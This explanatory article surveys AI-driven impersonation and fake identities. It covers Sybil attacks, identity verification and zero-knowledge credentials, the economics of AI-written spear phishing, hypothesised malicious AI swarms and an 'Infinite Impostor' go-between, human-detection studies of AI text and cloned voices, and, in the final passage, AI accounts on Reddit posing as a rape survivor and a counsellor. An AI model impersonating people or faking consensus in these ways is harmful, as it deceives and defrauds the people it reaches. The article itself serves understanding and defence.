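# AI impersonation at scale and proof that a human is behind an account

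## What are impersonation, fake identities and identity anchors?

Online impersonation means posing as a particular real person through an account, a message, a voice or a picture. Related deceptions include inventing people who do not exist and making one participant look like many. People did all of these things long before modern AI, and AI agents can now do them too. AI agents are programs built on an AI model that carry out tasks over many steps, such as browsing, writing messages or paying. One proposed defence ties accounts and agents to an identity anchor, which is something hard to copy or multiply, such as a document, a device or a body.

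The internet was built without an identity anchor. Its pioneers designed it so that people could take part without disclosing who they were, as Adler, Hitzig and colleagues recount in *Personhood credentials* (2024), a proposal for telling people from AI systems online. That choice protects dissidents who write under oppressive governments, but it also means that the people who run a website have to guess who or what is behind each account.

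Suppose a town forum with 400 members is voting on whether to close Mill Street to cars. Anyone with an email address can join under any name. Rosa Lind, who runs the bakery on Mill Street, opposes the closure. A property developer wants the closure and is willing to cheat to get it.

### Four questions about an account

When a new account votes, the forum's moderators might want to know several different things about it that people usually call "identity". If somebody is lying, the moderators may not be able to infer one of these things from another.

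An account with Rosa's name and photograph announces that the baker has changed her mind and supports the closure. The real Rosa knows nothing about it. This is impersonation, which Adler and colleagues define as taking on the likeness of a particular person. It works because the neighbours already trust Rosa. The moderators of a chat about traffic may not care much which person is behind an account, but other services have to. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), which sets the rules on identity checks for US federal agencies, gives the examples of making financial transactions and changing how fast a dam releases water.

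*Is this a person at all?* "Tom Berg, retired teacher" posts every morning about how quiet the street would be. There is no Tom Berg. An account that presents itself as a separate person who does not exist is a sockpuppet, and if software runs it without a human at the keyboard it is also a bot. The two often coincide but need not. Before capable AI, the operators of sockpuppets relied on basic automation or paid people in low-wage countries to play the parts, so a moderator who has established that a human hand types Tom's messages still has not established that Tom exists. When a fraudster assembles such a person from pieces of personal information, for dishonest gain, the term in NIST's *Glossary* is synthetic identity fraud. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also publishes the federal guidelines.)

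*Is this person here only once?* The developer opens sixty accounts and votes sixty times, pretending to be sixty people. Even a perfect CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep software out, would not prevent this, since one human can solve sixty of them. A detector of AI-written text would not help either, because fake accounts can mislead people without posting any. Adler and colleagues describe a crowd of automated accounts that only repost what real people have written, which gives readers a false idea of how many people agree. These are examples of a Sybil attack, in which someone gains influence over a system by controlling many identities that it treats as separate participants. On a much larger scale, the US Federal Communications Commission received nearly 18 million bot-generated comments in 2017 during its consultation on repealing net neutrality protections.

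*For whom is this agent acting?* An account states openly that it is an AI agent and says it speaks for a resident who is too busy to post. It is an AI, but the resident is invented and the agent works for the developer. Honest arrangements of this kind depend on delegation, in which a person grants an agent limited authority to act in that person's name. The deception here is hiding whose goals the agent serves. This can also become a Sybil attack. If five agents claim to have different principals (the people they act for) but share one, they make a single opinion look like a small movement.

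Moderators who settle one of these questions may learn little about the rest. Checking passports would expose the false Rosa, but it would also give the moderators everybody's legal name, which they don't need to run a vote. A personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a person without revealing which one, would stop the developer from voting sixty times, but the developer could still name a single permitted account "Rosa Lind". Adler and colleagues acknowledge that because their credential does not validate anyone's legal identity, it deters impersonation only indirectly, by making it harder for a suspended user to come back.

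### Why counting participants takes an authority

The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Brian Zill suggested the name, after a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which machines that belong to strangers store one another's files or share calculations. These networks guard against faulty machines by giving the same job to several, but this protection fails if one machine poses as several. Douceur distinguished the entity, which is the actual machine, from the identity, which is the persistent label under which it appears to others. He asked how a machine that receives only messages could verify that two identities belong to two different entities.

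If no trusted authority confirms the match between identities and people, a system can test newcomers itself or rely on members it has already accepted to vouch for them. Douceur proved that both methods can let fake identities through, and the proofs also apply to Mill Street.

Suppose moderators set every new account a computing puzzle that keeps an ordinary laptop busy for a minute. Someone with fifty times the computing power can pass as fifty people. The moderators must also test all the accounts at the same moment, because otherwise one machine can solve the puzzles one after another and create unlimited false accounts. If the moderators instead let any three members vouch for a newcomer, whoever controls three accounts can admit as many more as they like. To prevent both kinds of cheating, all participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to validate everyone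 else simultaneously, and each newcomer would need more members to vouch for them than there are cheats. Douceur judged that no large system could meet those conditions.

The result has an important limit when applied to people, because Douceur deliberately left direct physical links out of the model. He excluded them because a physical link already amounts to a kind of centrally supplied identification. Unlike the machines in the model, people can meet, and Douceur observed that existing methods for establishing human identities online generally depended on some direct physical contact.

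A system can also depend on an outside authority without saying so. Some of the networks that Douceur examined identified machines by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates those addresses. A forum that asks for a phone number relies on phone companies in the same way. The social network X requires a unique phone number from each contributor to its Community Notes feature to limit fake contributors. The risk is that phone companies never agreed to ensure that each number belongs to a different person. Virtual numbers are now easy to get, and Adler and colleagues rate phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware security keys as too plentiful to show that one user is distinct from another.

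An openly appointed authority still needs a way to make sure that each participant gets exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for this, and that in practice someone has to do it by hand or in person, at some cost. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Douceur's proof therefore leaves the problem to be solved when people sign up.

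### From enrolment to recovery

Suppose the moderators give in and ask the town library to verify members. The library becomes an issuer, the body that checks a person and gives out a credential. Each member's online identity then goes through four stages, and the anchor it depends on changes from one stage to the next.

Enrolment is the identity check done before a credential is issued. The federal guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues divide it into three steps. When Rosa brings her driver's licence to the desk, the librarian first takes down enough details to tell her apart from anyone else in town, including any other Rosa Lind. This step is called resolution. Next comes validation, in which the librarian confirms that the licence is genuine and its details are correct. The last step is verification, in which the librarian checks that Rosa's face matches the photograph. Rosa's new identity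 now rests on a document, the state's records and her body. The librarian should also check that she does not already hold a credential, which is called a uniqueness check. Services differ widely in how much of this they require. The guidelines allow for services with no identity check, but at their strictest level a trained agent must deal with the applicant in an on-site session and collect at least one biometric, such as a fingerprint or a facial image.

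NIST defines a credential as something that binds an identity to at least one authenticator (such as a password, phone or security key) that the person possesses and controls. So although the librarian looked at Rosa's face, the forum will check her phone from now on.

The phone usually contributes a digital signature. It creates two keys, which are long, mathematically related numbers. The private key stays on the phone, and the public key can go to anyone. To sign a message, the phone computes a signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. Because the signature depends on the exact message, it fails the check if someone copies it onto another one. Signing does not hide the message, which would require encryption. The security of signatures rests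 on problems such as factoring very large numbers. Adler and colleagues reported in 2024 that nobody knew an efficient method for some of these problems. The library uses its own keys to sign a statement that it has checked the holder of Rosa's public key, and the forum can verify that statement without calling the library each time.

At login, the forum's server sends the phone a random number that it has never used before. The phone signs the number and returns it, and the server checks the signature. If the server reused numbers, an eavesdropper could record a reply and play it back later. According to NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, a successful login demonstrates that the claimant has possession and control of an authenticator bound to the account. The forum can only infer that the claimant is Rosa, because her nephew could also log in if he had her phone and PIN, and so could an AI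 agent to which she has given access.

Then Rosa drops the phone in the river. NIST recognises four general ways back into an account. She can use a recovery code she wrote down at enrolment, have a new code sent to an address on file, have one sent to a trusted associate she named beforehand, or repeat part of the original identity check with her licence and her face. The last option is open only to people who went through an identity check to begin with, because otherwise there is no earlier result to compare the claimant against. If an emailed code is enough to replace the phone, anyone who can read Rosa's email can take the account, however strong her login is. NIST requires a notification to the account holder after every recovery, so that the real Rosa has a chance of noticing if someone else did it.

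### Hard to copy, hard to multiply

An identity anchor that is hard to copy protects against impersonation, and one that is hard to multiply protects against fake identities, but many anchors have only one of these properties. A private key inside a security chip is very hard to copy, so it is a good defence against someone posing as Rosa, but the developer can easily get more keys by buying more chips. Each person has only one face, but anyone can copy it by taking a photograph. Douceur noted in 2002 that most earlier research on electronic identities had focused on making them persistent and unforgeable, and little of it had examined whether two identities were distinct.

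Technical papers on AI agents also use "identity anchor" for a key or identifier that belongs to the agent itself. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a controller generates a pair of keys for an agent and registers an identifier for it on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. That identifier is the agent's identity anchor, which other agents can look up to confirm that they are dealing with the same agent as before. This is useful because agents move between platforms and often have no prior relationship with one another. But the identifier by itself does not limit how many agents one person registers, and in trials on a test network the ledger fees stayed below one US dollar. The moderators on Mill Street could confirm that agent 7 is the same agent as before, but not whether a resident is behind it or whether the same developer also runs agents 8 to 60.

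A human anchor is an identity anchor meant to show that a living person stands behind an account or agent. Adler and colleagues use the term "root of trust" and list government IDs, biometrics and social graphs (records of who knows whom) as candidates. All of these also reveal a great deal about the person.

### Proving a fact without showing the evidence

Rosa's signed credential has that drawback. If she shows it to the forum, the moderators can check the library's signature, but they can also read whatever the library signed, perhaps her name and date of birth, so her vote on Mill Street is no longer secret from them. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that avoids this by letting someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

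An old example with two balls shows how this is possible. One ball is red and the other green, but they are otherwise identical. Rosa wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ in colour. The friend holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, either swaps the balls or leaves them, and brings them out. Rosa then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the friend is confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

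Software does something similar with signed data. Rosa's phone can prove to the forum's server that it holds a credential with a valid signature from the library, without disclosing the credential. The same technique can show that a person is over eighteen without revealing their birthday. It can also show that this credential has not yet been used to vote on Mill Street, which is what the moderators wanted to know. The server checks the proof mathematically without learning anything about who is voting.

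However, the proof establishes only that the library signed a credential, and the library may have signed it in error. If a librarian mistakenly enrolled the developer twice under two names, both credentials will produce valid proofs, and the forum will count two votes.

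## Why could AI agents make impersonation a mass phenomenon?

To fool Rosa Lind's neighbours, an impersonator has to find out how she writes, who her friends are and what she has already said about Mill Street, then reply to people in character. The developer might spend an afternoon on one well-liked baker, but hardly on each of the forum's 400 members. In *The End of Trust*, Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday (2026) call this limit the fidelity-scale trade-off: a deception could be convincing or widespread, but not easily both. They argue that online security has relied on this unacknowledged limit for decades, and that AI agents are removing it.

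### Why scam emails were so crude

The email about a fortune stuck in Nigeria illustrates the trade-off. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why fraudsters who invent stolen millions, corrupt officials and near-death escapes don't name a less suspicious country. On one website cataloguing these emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country.

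Herley argued that scammers used implausible emails to save labour. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but a person has to carry on a long correspondence with anyone who replies. Someone who writes back for two weeks and then grows suspicious has wasted two weeks of the scammer's time and paid nothing. An absurd opening story puts such people off at the start and leaves the most gullible. By this reasoning, a more plausible email would attract more replies, and even more eventual victims, yet earn less. The explanation comes from a mathematical model, not from scammers' own accounts, but it is consistent with the fact that skilled liars opened with such unconvincing stories.

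Convincing attacks, by contrast, were hard to scale. Herley's later paper *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) sorts attacks by how their costs grow. Spam is scalable because doubling the number of recipients adds little to the cost. Attacks that require research on each target are not scalable, because twice as many targets mean twice the work. Criminals who do that research therefore need unusually valuable targets, which are rare. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* gives the example that fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) adds that knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

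Most people with careless habits escaped harm because nobody found it worthwhile to target them. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern across computer crime, where an attacker could target a few victims thoroughly or many superficially, but almost never many thoroughly.

### When is a target worth attacking?

A criminal who wants money has to earn more from an average attempt than the attempt costs:

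p × G > C

Here p is the chance that a target pays, G is what the criminal gets if they do, and C is the cost of one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If one target in a hundred pays, G has to be more than a hundred times C for the scam to be profitable. If C falls by 90%, so does the smallest payoff worth pursuing.

Spear phishing means sending an email that uses personal details to get a particular person to click a harmful link. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues report that researching and writing one such email by hand took them about 34 minutes, based on the four targets they timed. Their AI tool did both for about four cents.

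For their economic model, the researchers assumed 30 minutes of manual work at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, and a payoff of $136 for each successful fraud. Slightly over half the recipients in their trial clicked, whether a human expert or the AI had written the email. No credible estimate existed of what share of clicks lead to a successful fraud, so they used the median conversion rate from legitimate marketing, 2.35%.

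| For each target | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the target pays | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Average income | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Cost of the attempt | $2.75 | $0.14 |
| Smallest payoff worth pursuing | about $215 | about $11 |

The AI's emails are no better than the expert's, but they are cheap enough to make a tailored attack profitable even against someone who could be tricked out of only $50.

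These profit estimates are sensitive to the assumptions. Heiding and colleagues expect the model to overstate profits because it leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. With US wages and their lowest conversion rate, 0.6%, even the AI emails lose money. They also estimate that the labour to build such a tool costs $16,120, so an attacker facing the median conversion rate and Russian wages would have to target about 10,000 people to break even. Like spam, tailored phishing would then be expensive to set up, cheap to extend and profitable only in volume.

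The price of writing the emails has since fallen further. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts it at $0.002 to $0.004 per email, once the attacker has the details about the recipient. Attackers can also tolerate some mistakes by the AI. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a model's errors ruin one attack in ten, the attacker loses only a tenth of the income, whereas a hospital or an airline could not accept such a failure rate.

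### The Infinite Impostor

Zafar and colleagues extend this reasoning from emails to whole relationships. A person used to have to choose the target, study them, invent a character, hold the conversation and collect the money. They argue that AI agents can do all of this in a loop, using each exchange to improve the next, until the cost of one more target "approaches zero" while the quality stays high.

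If Zafar and colleagues are right, several familiar defences stop working because they rely on convincing deception taking time and effort. Staff training teaches people to look for bad grammar and generic greetings, which appeared because scammers put little effort into each message. A seller's long, friendly history on a marketplace was good evidence because it took years to build, but agents could build thousands of them in parallel. Small frauds, such as a fake application fee for a flat, would become worth tailoring to each victim. Zafar and colleagues compare the result to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot tell good sellers from bad ones offer everybody less, and the honest sellers leave.

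The claim that cost approaches zero while quality stays high relies on the study by Heiding and colleagues and another paper on spear phishing, not on a new experiment. Those studies concern emails, which are much easier to automate than a friendship that has to last for months.

Zafar and colleagues propose the idea of an Infinite Impostor, an AI agent that secretly sits between two people who already trust each other and poses to each as the other. Suppose Rosa has bought flour from the same miller for ten years. They think they are writing to each other, but both are writing to an agent that passes their messages along and collects whatever is valuable in them. Because Rosa and the miller already trust each other, the agent doesn't have to earn their trust as an ordinary impostor would. A human swindler might manage this with one pair of people, but Zafar and colleagues expect that an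 agent could do it with any number of pairs at once.

They present this as a concept and report no case of it. Their main example is a landlord and a prospective tenant, who have no earlier relationship to exploit. They also claim that no method of authenticating people could expose the go-between, because the people at both ends are real. That is true of a check that shows only that someone is a real person, since Rosa and the miller would both pass it, but it is too strong as a general claim. If the two had exchanged public keys in person at the bakery and signed every message, the agent could forward a signed invoice but could not change the account number on it.

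### From one impostor to a swarm

The developer may have less use for a false Rosa than for a crowd of invented residents. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article that *Science* published in 2026, describe what such a crowd could become. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

- The agents keep persistent identities and memories.
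- They pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, to the platform and to people's replies.
- They need very little human oversight.
- They can operate across several platforms.

On Mill Street, the AI agent posting as "Tom Berg" would remember in June what it told a neighbour in March. Agents would use the sixty accounts to give different reasons for closing the street, drop the reasons that annoyed people, and comment on articles in the local newspaper as well, all without the developer's supervision. An older botnet would have posted the same slogan from all sixty accounts on a schedule.

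Schroeder and colleagues trace the threat to five advances. Agents can now coordinate without waiting for central commands, so one operator might run thousands of personas. They can map who talks to whom and find the communities most open to a message. They can also imitate human slang, faces and posting rhythms. This could make them harder to detect, because platforms mostly catch coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be independent. They may learn to run huge numbers of small trials and spread whichever wording works best. Finally, they never have to stop, so they could stay active in a community for years and slowly shift its language and norms.

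Schroeder and colleagues predict that the central harm will be fabricated consensus. People often rely more on what others around them seem to believe than on evidence, and this is usually sensible. If thirty neighbours have separately concluded that the closure will help the street, their errors partly cancel out, and the shared conclusion deserves some weight. If one developer wrote all thirty opinions, they contain no more information than one. Rosa can't tell that the posts have a single author, so she gives them far too much weight, and when she repeats the view to her customers, a real person is spreading it too. A swarm could do this in groups that normally disagree with each other, making them appear to agree across political lines.

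None of this requires false statements, so a fact-checker might find nothing to correct. Schroeder and colleagues call their predictions "conditional claims", which are more likely to come true where platforms reward engagement and do little to establish where posts come from. They also expect some opposing trends, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on accountable news outlets.

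### How close is planetary scale?

"Planetary scale" is a loose phrase, but read strictly it would mean that convincing, individually tailored deception can reach anyone online, as crude spam does now, and continue for as long as its operator likes. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites an International Telecommunication Union estimate that 74% of the world's people used the internet in 2025. That is about six billion people. Researching and writing one email to each of them by hand, at 34 minutes per email, would keep 1.7 million people busy for a year. With AI, at $0.003 per email, the writing alone would cost about $18 million.

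The evidence is therefore firmest for the step of producing cheap tailored text, although the quality of that text varies by language. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, who examine the risk in Mali and Ethiopia, report that language models perform much worse in many African languages than in English. They warn against treating this as protection, since moderation software has the same weakness and attackers can hire local speakers.

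Someone who generates six billion messages still has to deliver them. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists access to delivery infrastructure among the remaining constraints on fraud by AI agents, along with conversational delays and how realistic the agents' characters are. Herley observed that an attack that reaches millions also alerts defenders and attracts competitors who go after the same victims. Zafar and colleagues concede that while a single fake seller may look exactly like an honest one, a fleet of them leaves patterns, because "scale itself produces structure". It is unknown whether agents could vary their behaviour enough to hide those patterns across a whole platform.

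The chance of success, p, may not stay constant either. Someone who receives one message a year that mentions their work and friends may well believe it, but someone who receives ten a day will probably learn to distrust them all, including those from honest senders. Heiding and colleagues note that the large profits in their model may last only until people and companies adapt.

The best evidence on whether criminals have automated entire relationships comes from interviews with 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations, most of them survivors of trafficking, in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025). In these frauds, workers in guarded compounds befriend strangers online for weeks and then steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments. The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people and found that 87% of the staff did the early work of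 finding victims and winning their trust, nearly all of it by text and from scripts.

AI agents look ideal for this work, and in a week-long trial volunteers trusted an AI partner more than a human one. All 34 insiders the team interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day to translate, polish and draft replies, but none described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. The main obstacle was price, because trafficked labour still cost less than AI. The comparison in the table above assumed a wage of $5.47 an hour, and trafficked workers cost their captors less than that.

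High prices can fall quickly and stop being a barrier. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues still found some of the AI attacks they tested too expensive to use widely, but they noted that a small model already beat the original GPT-4 on one of their tasks at a hundredth of the price. Police raids on the compounds would also encourage automation, since software doesn't need housing. Gressel and colleagues predict that full automation of the trust-building stages is inevitable, and their interviews did find growing automation of the first contact and the early conversation.

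**Collecting the money.** The same insiders said that once a victim trusts the scammer, a senior specialist takes over, because bosses won't risk weeks of preparation on anyone less skilled. Collecting the money has also limited other kinds of cybercrime. Herley explains that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves have to recruit go-betweens who forward the money by irreversible means, and each go-between can handle only one or two transfers. A thief with a million passwords and twenty go-betweens can empty perhaps forty accounts. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million. Cryptocurrency has probably loosened this limit, since victims of romance-baiting send the money themselves, but scammers still have to launder the proceeds.

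Political operators who want to change minds don't need to collect anything, so what limits them is how much attention they can get. During the 2016 US election campaign, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used people to run a large network of fake Twitter accounts. A 2023 study by Eady and colleagues, cited by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, found that 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content. It detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

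Schroeder, Cha and colleagues take this to show the limits of human labour. In their view, people were too slow and expensive to tailor their posts and learn from the results, and AI could remove that handicap. They add that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout would not measure. But the number of posts may not have been what limited the operation. If nearly everyone ignored the accounts, or if those who saw them had already made up their minds, a thousand times as many posts might achieve just as little. The 2016 data cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody ran a comparable operation with adaptive agents, so the claim that a swarm would change opinions in a real election is still an inference.

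There is some evidence that AI has weakened the trade-off between how convincing propaganda is and how much of it can be produced. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research by Wack and colleagues on a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility, but it did not measure whether the campaign became more influential.

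In 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms of AI agents were conducting influence operations at scale. They propose four levels for judging future cases. At the first level, people use AI to write or translate. At the second, people direct a set of invented characters that each keep their own identity. At the third, agents respond to their audience and coordinate with less supervision. At the fourth, which they regard as speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The campaign that Wack and colleagues studied belongs at the first level, because AI changed its supply of articles.

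They expect campaigns that combine people and machines to appear before any autonomous swarm does. The AI drafts, translates and tests the messages, and real people, including influencers, activists and apparently ordinary citizens, choose the ones they like and post them from their own accounts. A centrally organised campaign can then pass for a spontaneous movement. On Mill Street, the developer would supply sixty residents with well-written posts, and a real person would be behind every account.

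## How convincingly can AI pass for a person, or for a particular person?

The developer's cheap fakes on Mill Street work only if people believe them. "Tom Berg, retired teacher" only has to pass as human, because none of the neighbours has met a Tom Berg, but the false Rosa has to pass as a particular woman who sells bread to half the forum. Researchers have tested the first kind of deception far more often than the second, mostly with strangers who talk or listen for a few minutes.

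### Typing with a stranger

Most text-based experiments follow the imitation game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, now known as the Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first circulated in 2025), an interrogator chats on a split screen with a person and an AI model. Both try to seem human, and the interrogator then picks which one is the person. Interrogators who can't tell them apart will pick the AI about half the time.

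In 1,023 games of up to five minutes, interrogators tried to tell a person from an AI. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular character, they picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56% with the same instructions. Without a character to play, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and Llama to 38%. The interrogators were not just guessing, since they picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23% of its games. The players were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid participants found online.

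Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and a fixed fifteen minutes. Even with the extra time, interrogators picked GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, as the human in 59% of its games, and Llama in 56%.

A machine can beat a human at this game because interrogators go by their own idea of how people and machines behave. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would never be so rude. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a person would. Interrogators who asked about the weather or human experiences did worst, perhaps because the models had learned from so much writing on those subjects. The most accurate ones typed something bizarre or tried to make the model abandon its instructions, but few people tried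 this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Interrogators who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots had no consistent advantage.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, conclude instead that it is premature to claim language models pass the test. They followed Turing's original instructions more closely, using GPT-4, and only one participant mistook the model for a human. But GPT-4 is an older model, and its successor GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA in Jones and Bergen's games when it wasn't given a character to play. The two sets of results are compatible if passing depends on the model and its instructions.

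English-speaking Americans might also be unusually easy for a model to imitate, because they have written so much online. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, recorded in advance a prediction that Finns would do better at spotting ChatGPT 5.2, because there is less Finnish for a model to learn from and spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. The prediction failed. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three judges could not decide. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate ability to spot the AI, perhaps as good as two right answers in three, but there is no evidence of one in these results.

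In 23 rounds, the judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but they were right in only two. In earlier imitation games between groups of people, language had been the best way to catch an outsider. Here it misled the judges because they had an outdated idea of what AI could do. The model had also written its own character description, so a convincing performance no longer required a researcher to design one. However, the experiment's software gave the model the length of the human's answer, an advantage that a real impostor might lack.

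There is less evidence about group conversations, such as those on forums. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes discussions among 17 people and 19 language models, in which each participant judged whether the others were human. Participants sometimes mistook models for humans, though human traits remained partly recognisable.

### Voices and faces

Listeners do a little better with recorded voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people and played real and cloned clips to 300 listeners. The listeners identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, where guessing would have given 50%. Longer clips and unscripted speech made the task easier. The clips averaged about five seconds, so a real phone call would give the listener more speech to judge.

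In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that 50 listeners labelled voice clones as human almost as often as real recordings (58% and 62% of the time). A separate group of 50 heard AI-generated voices that didn't copy anyone, and labelled 41% of them as human. However, the researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, and these cues might have helped listeners identify the real voices.

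The largest of these listening studies suggests that better fakes may also harm people who are telling the truth. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compares 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game with results from the same game in 2021. Players' accuracy on fake speech barely changed, from 73% to 71%, but their accuracy on real speech fell from 73% to 64%. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine recordings, which would weaken audio as evidence in court or in journalism.

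Part of that fall may come from the game. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners labelled 81% of the real voices as human when the fakes around them were easy to spot, but only 62% of the same recordings when the fakes were clones. Players in 2026 heard more sophisticated fakes than players in 2021, so they may have been second-guessing themselves during the game without distrusting every voice message they receive at home.

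A spoken conversation is harder to fake than a single sentence. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded people talking with nine speech-to-speech AI systems, then asked 397 online judges whether the second speaker was human. None of the systems came close to passing. Their replies made sense and were consistent with what had been said earlier, but their speech had too regular a rhythm, stress in the wrong places and few "um"s. The test used 2025 systems and dialogues of 20 to 60 seconds, so it doesn't establish a lasting limit.

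| Study | What people heard | AI judged human | Real people judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Short clips, with clones | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Single sentences, with clones | 58% | 62% |
| Müller and Choong | Clips from 138 speech generators | 29% | 64% |
| Li and colleagues | Spoken dialogues | 7–31% | 87% in English, 70% in Chinese |

People can no longer tell real photographs of faces from AI-generated ones. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which participants did no better than chance, and Lavan and colleagues cite others in which people judged the artificial faces to be human more often than the real ones. Results for video vary with the material. In some studies of people talking, viewers barely beat chance, but in a large study of fabricated political speeches they were right at least 80% of the time. Famous politicians may be easier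 to judge because viewers know how they normally speak. Müller and Choong cite a 2024 review of 56 studies with 86,155 participants that found average accuracy of 55.5% across all media.

None of these figures comes from live video calls. Someone on a call can interrupt or ask an unexpected question, unlike someone watching a recorded clip, but has to decide on the spot whether the other person is real and can't replay anything.

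### Passing for someone the listener knows

The false Rosa must do more than seem human. The background her neighbours share with the real Rosa gives them some protection, though perhaps not much. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, students could quiz each other about campus slang and places to have lunch, and they were better at identifying the human than the online participants were. They still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student 69% of the time. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which a model used the slang fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

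A language model can predict many of a specific person's survey answers from a long interview with them. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it answer a standard social survey as each person would. Because people's answers vary, participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart. The simulations matched a person's answers 85% as well as that person matched their own. Most impostors don't have a two-hour interview with their target. Chatting with someone who knows the target is also a different task from predicting survey answers, and the study didn't test whether anyone would mistake a simulation for the real person.

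Barrington and colleagues tested recognition of a particular voice by playing two clips to 304 other listeners and asking whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time. They rarely said so about two different people with similar voices, so they weren't just agreeing to everything. But they had heard the speaker in only one short clip, so the result may not apply to someone like Rosa's sister, who has listened to her for forty years.

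Knowing the speaker seems to sharpen some judgments of a cloned voice. In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, people who knew the speaker rated clones no more trustworthy, attractive or competent than genuine recordings, and sometimes less so, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. But the experiment measured impressions, and a listener can find a voice slightly off without concluding that it is fake. Familiarity may even distort the judgment, according to CREST, a British research centre on security threats. Listeners in its tests with celebrity voices relied on what they knew about the celebrity instead of on the sound.

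*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to the real situation. Seven pairs of relatives or friends took part, and one member of each pair received a scam call in the other's cloned voice, apparently from the other's number. The combination was highly persuasive. Because the study had only seven pairs and based its analysis on interviews, it cannot give a success rate or separate the effect of the voice from that of the familiar number. Participants thought such a call would work best in a family emergency, and the only immediate defence they could suggest was a codeword agreed in advance.

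Laboratory results can understate or overstate how convincing an AI would be in ordinary life. Interrogators in a Turing test know that one of their partners is a machine and spend the whole conversation looking for it, whereas Rosa's neighbours have no particular reason to be suspicious. This makes the test harder for the AI. But a neighbour who does become suspicious can check in ways that a stranger can't. She can ask what happened when the oven broke at Easter, or walk into the bakery and ask Rosa about the vote. Friends also care more about the answer than someone in an experiment, who loses little by guessing wrong. Zafar and colleagues argue that an agent placed between two friends could draw on their shared history, which would weaken the first of these checks, but none of these experiments tested that.

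### Contact that lasts for days or months

One experiment avoided an artificial setting by running on Reddit without users' knowledge. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Change My View, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some, they claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers also had a model infer the age, sex and politics of the person they were answering from that person's earlier posts.

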